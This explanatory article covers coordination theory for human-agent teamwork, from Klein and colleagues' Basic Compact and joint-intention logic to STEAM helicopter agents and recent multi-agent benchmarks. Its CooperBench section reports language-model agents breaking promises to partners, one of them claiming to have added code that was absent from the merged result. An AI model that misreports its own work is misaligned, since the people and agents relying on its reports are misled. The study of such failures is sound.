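# Coordination and Observability Requirements in Human-Agent Teamwork

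## What joint activity is

Human-agent teamwork is work that people and AI agents do together, with each one's actions depending on the other's. An agent here is any machine system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, such as an airliner's flight automation, a robot, or a program that runs on a language model. In 2004, a group of researchers from cognitive engineering and software-agent research argued that a machine needs more than skill at the task to be a good partner. They said people must also be able to anticipate what it will do, see what it is doing and redirect it, and the machine must do its share of the coordination.

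A mathematical search from early 2026 illustrates that work. Donald Knuth, the computer scientist and author of *The Art of Computer Programming*, had spent several weeks on a problem about a cubic grid of m × m × m points. Three arrows leave each point, one to the next point in each direction, and arrows at the edge of the grid wrap round to the opposite side. Knuth wanted a general rule for dividing all the arrows into three closed tours that each visit every point exactly once. His friend Filip Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic language model that can write and run programs, and told it to update a file of notes after every run. Claude found a rule for odd values of m in about an hour, over 31 explorations, according to the software engineering publication Engineer's Codex. Stappers then tested the rule for all odd m from 3 to 101, and Knuth proved it by hand.

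*Notes on Knuth's Hamiltonian Cycles Paper* (2026) reports that Stappers had to remind Claude repeatedly to write up its progress and restart sessions after crashes, and that he lost the state of the search several times. The reminders and restarts added nothing to the mathematics, but Stappers needed them to keep his work and Claude's connected, and without them the later explorations would have had much less to build on. Claude did worse on even values of m. It found solutions for 4, 6 and 8 but could not generalise them, and eventually stopped writing correct programs.

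### Two criteria

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) defines a joint activity as an extended set of behaviours that several people carry out while coordinating with each other. The activity may last a minute or two, as when a customer pays a cashier, or years, as when two researchers write a paper. The paper sets two criteria for such an activity: an intention to cooperate, and interdependence between what the parties do.

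The parties must intend to produce something different from what any one of them could make alone. David Woods, one of the four authors, put it this way in 2002: "It's not cooperation if either you do it all or I do it all." Their motive matters little. People may join forces because neither has all the skills, a second point of view makes the result richer, two work faster or catch each other's errors, they enjoy the company, or the boss has told them to.

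The parties do not need a common goal either, a point on which the group departed from earlier accounts. One older definition of team coordination assumed a shared goal, and one of Klein's, from 2001, assumed both a shared goal and a script that everybody understands. Drivers on a motorway are going to different places and follow rules and conventions rather than a shared script, but each must still adjust to the others to arrive safely. Another definition described coordination as managing the dependencies between activities, but left out how people settle conflicts between their goals.

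Parties are interdependent when what each one does depends significantly on what the other does. Two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms are not performing a duet. Two authors who each write half of a paper and then staple the halves together are working in parallel, even if they sincerely want a joint product. The same is true of army units that set out on related missions under one timetable and have no further contact. In each case, one party could change how it works without the other having to respond.

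By this test, Stappers and Claude were engaged in a joint activity. Each new exploration started from the notes and instructions left from the last exchange, and what Stappers did next depended on what Claude had found or failed to record. Knuth's proof is closer to the second half of the stapled paper, because he took over a finished construction and worked on it alone.

The intention criterion is harder to apply to a machine, because the definition refers to people and it is debatable whether software can intend anything. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, acknowledge this and use "intention" broadly, to mean whatever provides the impetus for an action, so that it covers both people and programs. Claude's part in the search meets the criterion only in this broad sense, in that Stappers gave it a goal and it acted on that goal.

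### From conversation to automation

The theory of joint activity began with the study of conversation. In *Using Language* (1996), the psychologist Herbert Clark described how much coordination an ordinary conversation takes. Each speaker has to follow the other while preparing a reply and come in at the right moment, usually with no script and no leader. Clark distinguished the joint activity as a whole from the joint actions that make it up, much as a waltz is made up of short sequences of steps. Every joint action has an entry, a body and an exit, and the partners have to agree, often without speaking, on when they have moved from one to the next.

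Klein and his co-authors thought Clark's account gave a stronger basis for understanding teams than earlier work on teams. They also warned against relying on a single analogy. Studying conversation reveals little about following a plan, taking orders from a leader or acting at a precisely timed moment, so they compared it with three other settings. Relay runners depend on long rehearsal and exact timing. Drivers in traffic coordinate with strangers they will never meet. High-school football teams have to understand and carry out their coaches' directions.

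Work with language-model agents can resemble either the rehearsed relay or the improvised conversation. Stappers did much of his coordinating as he went along, while Jarred Sumner did a good deal of his before he moved Bun, a JavaScript toolkit of about 535,000 lines, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, published by The Pragmatic Engineer, quotes him as saying he talked with Claude for about three hours before writing any code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that he works at Anthropic and used one of its models before its release, so his account is better evidence of how he worked than of how good the model is.

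The group turned from human teams to machines because they were dissatisfied with the usual way of dividing labour between people and machines. Since the 1950s, engineers had tried to list what each does well and assign tasks accordingly. Klein and colleagues objected that automated help changes the task that remains. They compared it to a five-year-old helping with the dishes. The adult washes less but supervises more, and may be no better off.

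Their long account of joint activity circulated as a preprint in June 2004 and appeared as a book chapter in 2005. In November 2004, the same four researchers and Robert Hoffman published a condensed version of it for computer scientists, known as the "Ten Challenges" paper.

### Four requirements and ten challenges

The "Ten Challenges" paper names four basic requirements of joint activity.

- The Basic Compact is the agreement, usually unspoken, to take part in the joint activity and to do the coordinating work that it requires.
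- Mutual predictability means that each party can anticipate the others' actions well enough to plan its own around them.
- Mutual directability is the capacity of the parties to change one another's course deliberately as conditions and priorities change.
- Common ground consists of the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share and take each other to share.

The 2005 chapter contains the same four ideas but ranks them differently. Its three requirements are predictability, common ground and directability. The Basic Compact comes under the criterion of intention, as the form that the parties' commitment takes. The chapter's closing summary changes this scheme slightly by making the Compact the foundation of everything else and listing the criteria as interdependence and an expectation that the activity will adapt to unexpected events.

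Whether the Compact is part of the definition of joint activity or one of four requirements is mostly a matter of presentation when both partners are people, but it could decide whether the concept applies to machines at all. Klein and colleagues held that no automation of their day, or on the horizon, could enter fully into the kind of Compact that people make. If the Compact is part of the definition, a strict reader would have to conclude that people and machines never engage in joint activity. If it is one of the requirements, a machine can be a partner that meets it in part. Klein and colleagues still spoke of teamwork with machines because they thought the idea helps designers avoid breakdowns in coordination.

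The paper derives ten demands on agent design from the requirements, and the chapter derives six. The table lists the ten and shows where the chapter covers each.

| Challenge (2004) | What it demands | Heading in the 2005 chapter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic Compact | The agent enters into the agreement to work together and helps to maintain common ground. | Basic Compact |
| 2. Adequate models | The agent models what the other participants intend and do, and whether they are in difficulty. | No heading of its own |
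| 3. Predictability | The agent acts predictably and can predict its teammates. | Interpredictability |
| 4. Directability | People can adjust and limit what the agent does. | Interpredictability |
| 5. Revealing status and intentions | The agent makes its state, aims and coming actions obvious to teammates. | Interpredictability |
| 6. Interpreting signals | The agent notices and understands its teammates' signals about their own state and aims. | Interpredictability |
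| 7. Goal negotiation | The agent can discuss and revise goals when the situation changes. | Goal negotiation |
| 8. Collaboration | Planning software treats every plan as provisional and open to give and take. | Goal negotiation |
| 9. Attention management | The agent helps to direct attention to what matters, without flooding people with messages. | Attention management |
| 10. Cost control | All team members help to keep down the effort that coordination takes. | Controlling costs |

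The chapter's remaining heading, coordination phases, has no counterpart among the ten. Under this heading, the agent must play its part in the entry, body and exit of each joint action and, above all, give evidence that it has finished or abandoned a piece of work. This requirement comes directly from Clark, and it also matters in practice because a person who cannot tell whether an agent has stopped does not know when to begin.

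### Three senses of autonomy

Klein and colleagues wrote that agents' intelligence and autonomy directly undermine people's confidence that the agents are predictable. Writers on agents use "autonomy" to mean the ability to do a task alone, permission to act, or operation without supervision, and the extent of the effect depends on which meaning is intended.

*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. Self-sufficiency is the ability to do a task without help, which a Roomba has when it vacuums a room. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, and the Mars rover had little of it because NASA's engineers controlled it tightly. A machine can have all of one and none of the other. For example, a computer that can draw up the options, choose among them and carry out the choice, but does each of these only when a person asks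 for it or approves it, is fully self-sufficient but has no self-directedness.

Self-sufficiency also depends on how broadly the task is defined. Johnson and colleagues point out that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if the task is small enough. The driverless cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition run over a set course, were built to complete that course by themselves, but they might have been unable to make a trip for groceries.

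Feng and colleagues define autonomy differently, as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. In this sense, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background unwatched has high autonomy, while an agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for advice has less. They grade agents by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The collaborator level comes nearest to joint activity, since both sides plan and execute, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time. Even at this level, the user and agent spend part of their time on separate tasks, and their exchange about progress and obstacles keeps this from being merely parallel work. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the same distinction as a design problem, citing research on trust which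 found that no single arrangement of human involvement suits every setting.

Tests of agents often fail to distinguish these meanings. Most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). These benchmarks measure whether a system can complete a task, not how much involvement it will require from its user.

Data on actual use show that people can give an agent more permission without supervising it less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asks its user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rose to above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic infers from this that they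 keep watching and step in when something goes wrong. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because a user who no longer approves each step has more occasion to interrupt. The figures also come from a single product, which people use overwhelmingly for software.

In the same data, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's turns lasted over 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes a few months earlier, while the median turn took about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth, even when new models came out, which suggests that something besides ability drove the longer unsupervised runs, such as users' growing trust or more ambitious tasks.

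An agent that needs little help can still take part in joint activity. Claude wrote and ran its search programs on its own, but the search depended on what it and Stappers exchanged between runs. Johnson and colleagues start from such dependencies in coactive design, their method for building human-machine teams. They ask what each party needs from the other before asking how much the machine should do alone.

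## What members of a team owe one another

When Stappers reminded Claude to write up its progress, he was asking for something a human colleague would have owed him. Klein and colleagues include such obligations in the Basic Compact, which people enter into informally. Runners enter into it by joining a relay team, and two people in an angry argument keep to it as long as they want the argument to continue.

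The parties have to maintain the Compact by continuing to show one another that it still holds. It can also be weak. International peacekeeping missions, whose members may be far apart or come from different cultures, can have trouble maintaining it. Some teams choose simpler plans because they know they could not manage complicated interactions.

### The duties in a two-car convoy

To explain the Compact, Klein and colleagues simplified an example from Cohen and Levesque's *Teamwork* (1991). Bob wants to drive home from a party but does not know the way. Alice does, and she is going somewhere near his home, so he plans to follow her until he recognises the streets. This may fail if Alice does not know he is following, because he will lose her if she speeds through traffic or runs a red light.

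Once Alice agrees to lead, she has to give up some of what she would do alone. She drives more slowly, lets her attention wander less, stays behind traffic instead of weaving through it, and passes up a shorter route if it is more complicated. Klein and colleagues describe this as relaxing short-term, local goals for the sake of longer-term ones. The longer-term goals can differ, as when Bob wants to get home and Alice only wants to do him a favour on her way.

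The simpler route also helps Alice stay predictable, which is another of her duties. On a main road, Bob can guess where she will go next even when a lorry comes between them. Predictability also includes how long the work will take, how difficult it is and what skill it demands, so Alice should warn Bob if the drive will take an hour and he is low on petrol.

The parties must also acknowledge each other's signals. Whoever receives a signal should confirm receipt, show how they have understood it, and indicate that they are preparing to act. In the convoy, when Alice indicates right and Bob then does the same, she knows from his one signal that he has seen hers, taken it to mean a turn, and prepared to follow.

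Team members also have to watch for misunderstandings and repair them. Suppose Alice expects Bob to know his way from the bridge, while he expects her to take him as far as his street. If she sees him hesitate at the bridge, she should stop and ask before she drives off.

All this takes effort, and each party must do its share. Alice watches her mirror, and Bob keeps up and uses his indicators. If he stops indicating, he saves himself a little effort but makes more for Alice, who has to work out what he is doing from his movements. The "Ten Challenges" paper adds that everyone should try to keep the total effort down. If Alice phoned Bob before every turn, she would keep him well informed but make the drive harder for both of them.

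Finally, either driver may leave the convoy but must tell the other. Klein and colleagues accept that people often have good reason to abandon a joint activity. The harm comes when one side leaves without saying so and the other keeps relying on the agreement. How soon anyone notices depends on the activity. A relay runner who refuses the baton has obviously quit. In a football game, so much of the coordination is hidden that it can be hard to tell who is still taking part. Lapses show sooner between players whose actions depend closely on each other, such as the quarterback and the center.

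The duties are hard to establish through a third person. Suppose somebody at the party tells Alice that Bob will be following her, and Bob is not sure whether she has agreed. When she turns down several side streets, he may infer that she is lost and give up, leaving her to circle back and look for him. If Bob briefly takes a wrong turn, Alice may conclude that he now knows his way and drive on without him. Both inferences are sensible because, although both drivers know the plan, neither is sure that the other has accepted it.

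Klein and colleagues conclude that Alice and Bob need to confirm the arrangement directly. The example is a thought experiment. A careful go-between could remove much of the doubt by carrying Alice's answer back to Bob and then telling her he had received it, but that would take more messages than a short conversation between the two of them.

### Why good intentions are not enough

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) first presented the convoy example in a stricter form in *On Acting Together*. They supposed that both drivers intend to make the trip and that each knows the other will do his part for as long as he does his own. They argued that even these conditions are not enough to hold a convoy together.

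One problem is that either driver may learn something the other does not know. If the leader realises he does not know where the follower lives, he must give up his intention to lead him there, and nothing in the arrangement stops the leader from speeding away. If the follower recognises his neighbourhood, he has achieved his goal and can pull over to enjoy the scenery without considering how the leader will react.

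The arrangement can fail even if neither of these things happens and both drivers are considerate. The follower knows that the leader might get lost, so he may mistake an ordinary turn for a sign that the leader is lost and make other plans. If the follower has car trouble, he may be afraid to stop in case the leader thinks he stopped because he knows the way. The leader may be ready to stop and help, but the follower cannot tell.

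The duty to announce withdrawal removes much of this doubt. If Bob has committed to signalling when he knows his way, Alice can take his silence to mean that he still needs her. Without that commitment, she can't use his silence to rule out any of the things she fears.

Another reason for the duties is that people who start something together may later be tempted to drop out. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that they may guard against this by committing themselves at the start, in an exchange as short as a proposal and a "Sure". Each may then rebuke the other for not doing their part.

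### Is the commitment an obligation?

Philosophers disagree about whether such a commitment obligates the partners. Michael Bratman holds that it need not. In 1992, he described what he called shared cooperative activity. *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman, 2003) lists its features as mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support.

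Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, builds acting together out of the ordinary intentions of individuals. His example is two people who share an intention to travel to Boston, and he sets five conditions that are together sufficient for it:

- Each intends that the two of them travel there.
- Each intends that this should happen partly because the other intends it too. The intentions interlock, which rules out throwing the other person into the boot of a car.
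- Each intends that their detailed plans should fit together and that they should respond to each other along the way.
- Each will keep the intention, other things being equal, if and only if the other does.
- All of this is largely out in the open between them.

In Bratman's account, partners support each other because consistency with their own intentions requires it. If one traveller intends that both should get to Boston, and knows that the other cannot manage the luggage, it would be irrational not to help. Bratman therefore needs no further rule that partners owe each other help. In his example of a string quartet, the members adjust to one another with great skill because each intends that they play the piece together. They could do so even if they all insisted that nobody was under any obligation.

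Gilbert (1990) disagrees in *Walking Together*. She imagines Jack and Sue out for a walk, with Jack drawing ahead. Sue is entitled to call after him with some impatience, and both of them understand this. Gilbert looks for the minimum conditions that would give Sue this right. Wanting to walk beside each other is not enough, since neither may know what the other wants. It is still not enough if they both know, or even if they have told each other. Jack would then be imprudent to stride ahead, and perhaps inconsiderate, but Sue would have no standing to complain.

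In Gilbert's view, two people must also openly express to each other that they are ready to accept the goal together. They become committed at the same moment, each on condition that the other does, and form what she calls a plural subject. Each then owes it to the other to do their part, and neither can end the obligation alone. Later writers usually call this bond a joint commitment.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* reports that many philosophers find the ban on leaving unilaterally too strong. They also raise the case of two men who raid a village together, one of whom is lazy about looking for loot. The two are plainly acting together, but because the raid is immoral, it is hard to see how the lazy one could be obligated to search harder. Gilbert replies that he does have an obligation, but not a moral one, and she says the same of people whose partners forced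 them to join. This protects her theory from the counterexamples but makes the obligation harder to explain, because she treats joint commitment as a basic notion that can't be reduced to more familiar ones.

Bratman argues that obligations, where they arise, come from a general moral principle that people should live up to expectations they have deliberately created in others. In *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, his reply to Gilbert, he notes that he and Gilbert agree that partners have to be bound together in what they do, and that knowing about each other's intentions is not enough.

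The Basic Compact is weaker than Gilbert's commitment because it requires only notice, while Gilbert also requires consent. Suppose Alice hears on the way that her child is ill. She ought to tell Bob that she is leaving, but it would be odd to say she needs his permission. If she leaves because she is bored, though, Bob has a fair complaint even if she tells him first. So she owes him at least notice, and whether she owes him more depends on why she is leaving and how far she has led him to rely on her.

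### The joint persistent goal

Levesque and colleagues derive the duty to give notice from a definition of joint commitment. They start with a single agent, which has a persistent goal p if it believes p is not yet true, wants p to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p can never be true, or that the reason for wanting it, q, no longer holds.

Partners can learn different things, so this definition can't be extended to two agents just by treating the pair as one and replacing each belief with a mutual belief. A mutual belief is one that both agents hold, that both believe the other holds, and so on without end. If one partner privately concludes that p is impossible, she has to drop the goal. But the extended definition requires the pair to keep the goal until both believe it is impossible, so her dropping it would mean that they were never jointly committed.

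To avoid this, Levesque and colleagues introduced the weak goal. A member has p as a weak goal if one of the following is true:

- She does not believe that p is true yet, and wants it to be.
- She believes that p is true, and wants this to become mutually believed.
- She believes that p can never be true, and wants this to become mutually believed.

A joint persistent goal can then be written as follows, where MB stands for mutual belief:

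JPG(p, q) = MB(not p) and MB(both want p) and [MB(each has p as a weak goal) until MB(p) or MB(p is impossible) or MB(not q)]

Two agents are jointly committed to a goal p if they mutually believe that p is not yet true and that they both want it to be. They must also continue to mutually believe that each has p as at least a weak goal, until they mutually believe that p has been achieved, that it is impossible, or that the reason for pursuing it no longer applies.

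In the convoy, the duty to speak up follows in six steps.

1. Alice and Bob are jointly committed to completing the convoy, so each must have it as a weak goal until they reach one of those mutual beliefs.
2. On the way, Alice realises that she does not know where Bob lives and concludes that the convoy cannot succeed.
3. An agent's goals have to be consistent with its beliefs, so she can no longer want the convoy to succeed. The joint commitment to the convoy itself is over.
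4. Bob knows nothing of this. They do not yet mutually believe that the convoy is impossible, so Alice must still have it as a weak goal.
5. She no longer wants it to succeed, and she does not believe that it has succeeded. The only form of weak goal left to her is to want it mutually believed that the convoy is impossible.
6. Unless she changes her mind, she will keep this new goal until she achieves it, and the usual way to achieve it is to tell Bob.

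If Bob recognises his street, the same reasoning applies, except that he believes the goal has been achieved and must make that known. Levesque and colleagues connect this with contracts. A contractor must be able to show the client that the work is complete, so contracts normally name concrete deliverables, and it would be strange to pay someone merely to think about something.

In the 1990 definition, the weak goal has no form for a member who privately believes that the team's goal has become irrelevant. Suppose that Bob has to be home tonight only because he expects a delivery in the morning, and Alice hears that the courier has cancelled it. Alice still thinks the convoy is possible and unfinished, so strictly she must go on wanting to complete it until both of them believe that the reason for it has gone. Yet the definition does not give her a goal of telling Bob about the cancellation.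 A later version, which the computer scientist Peter Stone sets out in his teaching slides, adds a form in which the member believes the goal is irrelevant and wants the team to know it. With this addition, the same six steps lead to a duty to tell Bob.

The proof depends on the generous assumptions that an agent who decides a goal is impossible never changes its mind, and that the partners can always eventually reach the right mutual belief. A driver whose phone is dead, or a robot that has lost its radio link, may have no way to reach that belief. Levesque and colleagues suggest building an expiry date into q, so that partners who lose touch are both released at a time they agreed on beforehand.

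The theory also requires Alice to keep leading even if she suspects that Bob is about to tell her he knows his way, which seems wasteful. Levesque and colleagues defend this by arguing that she can count on Bob to tell her if she is wasting her time, and that the convoy would fall apart if each of them quit at the first doubt. They compare the situation to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a problem in game theory in which two people who each make the safest choice for themselves end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

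A joint intention, in their terms, is a joint commitment to carry out an action while both parties believe throughout that they are doing it together. The need to maintain this shared belief explains the small signals people give when they cooperate, such as "Ready" at the start and "uh-huh" along the way.

SharedPlans, a theory that the computer scientists Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus developed in the 1990s, starts from the plan instead of the commitment. Levesque and colleagues had criticised an earlier version, by Grosz and Candace Sidner, for relying on individual intentions that could lapse in private. In Grosz and Kraus's version, a plan can be incomplete, and members can know only part of how to do their own share. Alice and Bob could have a shared plan before she had chosen a route, and Bob would never need to know all of it. Members also intend that their partners succeed, which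 gives them a reason to help as well as to report. The theory also covers contracting out, as when Alice asks a friend to lead Bob over the last mile.

### From commitment to predictability and observability

A duty to be predictable and observable at every stage is much broader than a duty to report success or failure. Klein and colleagues argue for the broader duty across both their texts.

1. In a joint activity, what each party should do depends on what the others do.
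2. Each party can therefore plan its own part only if it can anticipate the others' actions with reasonable accuracy.
3. Each party has committed itself to supporting the coordination, so it owes the others behaviour that they can anticipate.
4. What a party does next depends on its aims, its condition, its beliefs about the task and whether it is still taking part, and the others often cannot see these unless it shows them.
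5. Each party therefore owes the others a view of whatever they need to know in order to anticipate its actions.

The participants in a joint activity depend on one another by definition. That dependence can be slight, and then they owe one another little. Two authors who write separate halves of a paper, for example, need to predict little about each other beyond when each half will be ready.

Planning requires prediction, though this is less obvious. Even if Bob follows closely and reacts to Alice's brake lights, much as players in a quartet respond to each other from moment to moment, he needs time to react and has to assume that she will not stop suddenly on an empty road. How far ahead a partner must predict depends on how quickly it can respond and how serious a mistake would be. Prediction also matters in Bratman's theory, where one traveller can sensibly intend that *both* go to Boston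 only if he can be fairly confident that the other will keep to the plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a doubt about whether treating a partner as someone whose actions one predicts is compatible with really sharing an intention.

The commitment to work together turns a need for predictability into a duty to be predictable. Klein and colleagues write that because coordination depends on prediction, "it follows" that each party has a responsibility to be predictable, but a need does not create a duty by itself. A burglar may depend on a householder's regular habits, but the householder does not owe him regularity. Alice owes Bob predictability because she agreed to lead him. For Gilbert, she owes this to Bob in particular, while for Bratman, it would be irrational of her to intend that they both arrive and then drive in a way that loses him. Levesque and colleagues' definition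 of a joint persistent goal gives less support for a duty to be predictable, since it directly yields a duty to report the goal's status. Alice could satisfy that duty while changing lanes at random, as long as she did not make the convoy impossible.

Predictability does not always require observability. A simple machine that always does the same thing can be predictable without displaying its state, once people know how it works. A shared script can have a similar effect. When everyone knows the routine, even inaction is informative, because a partner who had seen a certain problem would have acted by now. But an adaptive agent will act differently as its aims or beliefs change, and its past behaviour will not reveal the change in time. Even team members who follow a script can falter, so the waiting runner in a relay watches how tired the incoming runner looks and may start more slowly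 if the pace is dropping.

Team members must be predictable as well as observable. Bob could have a perfect view of Alice and still be unable to follow her if she chose each turn on a whim. The "Ten Challenges" paper by Klein and his co-authors requires an agent to act "neither capriciously nor unobservably". It links the two by requiring agents to make their states, intentions and coming actions obvious so that others can predict them well enough.

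Levesque and colleagues' proof gives another reason for requiring observability, one that does not depend on prediction. When Alice finds that she cannot lead Bob home, she has to tell him even if he could forecast every turn she will take, because he would otherwise follow her for nothing. This argument requires less disclosure than the one from prediction, since Alice must reveal that the goal is out of reach but not that she is tired or about to change lanes.

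Neither argument requires a party to reveal everything. What the parties owe one another depends on what they have agreed to coordinate. Two people negotiating a contract, for example, need to be clear about what each clause means and whether an offer still stands. They do not have to disclose the lowest price they would accept, although doing so would make them easier to predict.

Drivers in traffic are the hardest case for the argument, because they have no common goal and have made no agreement with one another. Klein and colleagues still count them as parties to a Basic Compact to follow the rules of the road. Levesque and colleagues say that ordinary traffic involves no teamwork, and Bratman says much the same of strangers who avoid colliding on a crowded pavement. Drivers owe one another less than teammates do. A driver leaving the motorway should indicate, but she need not explain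 to the driver behind that she has changed her plans, whereas Alice would owe Bob that explanation.

People can have some duty to be predictable and visible to one another without a joint commitment, as drivers do. Drivers depend on each other's movements, none of them wants a crash, and law and ordinary morality forbid them to endanger one another. This is enough to require brake lights, indicators and steady driving. People who commit to working together also owe one another information that strangers may keep to themselves, such as where they are going, whether they are in difficulty and whether they still mean to carry on.

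Drivers also have a signal for when they cannot be predictable. Someone rushing a passenger to hospital may switch on the emergency flashers to warn other drivers that the car may not follow the usual rules. Those drivers still cannot tell what the car will do next, but they know to leave it more room.

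## How far a machine can take on these duties

Programmers can write some of these duties into software. Tambe (1997) did this in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* with STEAM, a set of teamwork rules for software agents, based on Levesque and colleagues' theory of joint commitment. His first team of agents flew simulated attack helicopters in a military training system.

Before STEAM, programmers wrote a plan by hand for every occasion when a pilot agent would need to coordinate. This worked for two or three pilots, but larger teams failed in ways nobody had foreseen. One commander finished an engagement and flew home alone, leaving its company at the battle position. On another mission, the only scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. The programmers could write a new plan for each failure only after seeing it happen, and the plans were of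 little use for any other kind of team.

### Duties written as rules

STEAM labels each activity in an agent's plan with whoever carries it out, which may be the whole team, a subteam or the agent alone. For example, engaging the enemy is labeled as the company's activity, and hiding a helicopter behind cover as its pilot's. Each agent records its own beliefs separately from what it thinks the team believes, and it can change the team record only as part of a team activity.

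To start a team activity, the leader broadcasts a request and the other members confirm in turn. If the confirmations do not arrive in time, the leader repeats the request. This prevents a pilot from setting off before the others have processed their orders. But the agents can't negotiate, and an agent that disagrees with its leader conforms.

A team activity can end because it has been achieved, has become unachievable or is no longer relevant. When an agent believes that one of these conditions holds, and its record of the team's beliefs doesn't include this, it has a reason to send a message. A further rule weighs the drawbacks of sending it. Suppose a pilot agent sees an enemy tank on the route home. The tank makes the flight plan unachievable, so the pilot tells the others to abandon the plan and evade the tank, instead of swerving away alone. The programmers specified that evasion requires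 the tank's position, so the pilot includes the coordinates in the same message.

STEAM also needs to know how each member's work contributes to the team's. A role is the set of activities that a member or subteam takes on, and programmers can specify three relations between roles:

- The team needs every role, as when a company can advance only if its scouts scout and the others wait for them.
- Any one role is enough, as when a company can keep fighting while at least one helicopter has ammunition.
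- One role depends on another, as when pilots in formation depend on the lead helicopter.

Agents learn of a failure by receiving a message, by observing evidence such as a destroyed helicopter, or by noticing that nobody holds a role. If the failure makes the team activity impossible, the team begins a repair, which is itself a team activity. When the cause is the loss of one critical role, the repair has four steps.

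1. Each agent works out which members or subteams have the abilities that the role requires.
2. It rules out any whose existing duties are already critical to the team.
3. One of the remaining candidates takes the role and announces this to the team.
4. That candidate drops any old duties that conflict with the new role.

If no one can take over, the team concludes together that the mission has failed, so a company that loses its only scout flies home instead of waiting.

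Tambe reports that STEAM handled all nine sample failures he had listed from the earlier system. All 283 of its rules worked unchanged for a second team of up to 16 transport and escort helicopters. Only 110 carried over to simulated football, partly because the players often didn't notice a teammate's mistake, such as a botched pass, and an agent can't step in for a teammate unless it can tell that the teammate has failed.

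STEAM's teams consisted entirely of software agents that ran the same rules and exchanged coded messages. Human pilots set the helicopter missions and judged the results favourably, but they were not members of the teams. The designers had specified in advance what counted as success, failure and a role. Within those limits, the agents did much of what the Compact requires of a partner. They confirmed that they were taking part, reported when a goal could not be achieved and covered for one another.

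### Tool or teammate?

People often notice things that no one has told them to look for. Alice can see Bob hesitate at the bridge and guess that he is lost, but a STEAM agent would need a rule about hesitation to do the same. Klein and colleagues describe a basic asymmetry in how well people and machines can coordinate. A person who works with a machine therefore has to do more than an equal share of the coordinating.

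Other researchers concluded that machines should not be called teammates. William Clancey, a computer scientist who worked on NASA's field research, preferred "assistant". In *Roles for Agent Assistants in Field Science* (2004), he studied the Apollo 17 astronauts and a group of scientists at a crater in the Canadian Arctic. The Arctic scientists each had their own projects, which they fitted together for mutual benefit. Clancey argued that the computer systems of the time could not collaborate in this way because they lacked the identity and purpose that consciousness provides.

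*Can Robots Be Teammates?* (Groom and Nass, 2007) argues that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so they may prove untrustworthy and human teams will reject them. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues for treating AI as a powerful tool under human control. He thinks seeing AI as a teammate encourages designers to imitate people when they should be exploiting what computers do differently, and obscures who is responsible when something goes wrong.

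Klein and colleagues accept that people and machines are unequal, but keep the idea of a team because designers can use it to work out what to build. If Bob follows a driverless car instead of Alice, he still needs to see it signal and to be warned if it cannot reach his street, whether or not the car has intentions, a sense of self or a project of its own. An engineer who dislikes the word "team" could derive the same requirements by asking what the driver behind needs to know.

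The word "teammate" makes more difference to users. Bob can take Alice's silence as a sign that all is well only because she has committed to speaking up. If he assumes the same of a car that nobody designed to report trouble, calling it a teammate has misled him. Shneiderman's concern about responsibility also remains, since a machine can't be held to account for failing to give a warning, so the people who build and deploy it have to answer for that.

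### Agreements between language-model agents

Klein and colleagues judged in 2004 that no foreseeable automation could enter fully into the Compact. At the time, machines could barely hold the kind of conversation in which people make such an agreement. Language-model agents can now propose a division of work, accept it and say what they will do next. Researchers have begun to test whether the agents do what they said they would, often by pairing them with each other.

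*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks based on 12 open-source software libraries. Each agent in a pair had to add a different feature to the same program. The two features were always compatible but usually required changes to overlapping code. Each agent saw only its own assignment and worked on a separate copy of the code, but could message its partner at any time. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features.

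Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that had to add both features. Three other models also did worse in pairs, though the gap was small for one that did badly in both conditions. In a smaller trial with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. This reduced conflicting edits for four of the five models but did not significantly improve any model's success rate. One pair agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use, so the program failed even though their edits did not conflict.

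The researchers read through 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause.

- In 42%, an agent had heard what its partner was doing but acted as if that work did not exist.
- In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, or the pair never made a promise that either could check. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so, but the merged code did not contain it.
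- In 26%, the agents failed to exchange what they needed to know. One asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer.

These are shares of the failures, so they do not show how often agents break promises. The separate copies also made the agents' task harder than much human teamwork, because the agents had to rely on what their partners told them, while two programmers can usually look at each other's code. Khatua and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training may have taught the models to distrust claims they can't verify, which would explain why the models ignored accurate reports.

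Specific agreements were rare, but they appeared mainly in successful runs. Some pairs assigned exact line ranges, and in others one agent proposed a split and the other confirmed it. When an agent sent a plan in its first message, 29.4% of runs ended in conflicting edits, compared with 51.5% when it did not. This is only a correlation, but it held at seven of the eight difficulty levels compared.

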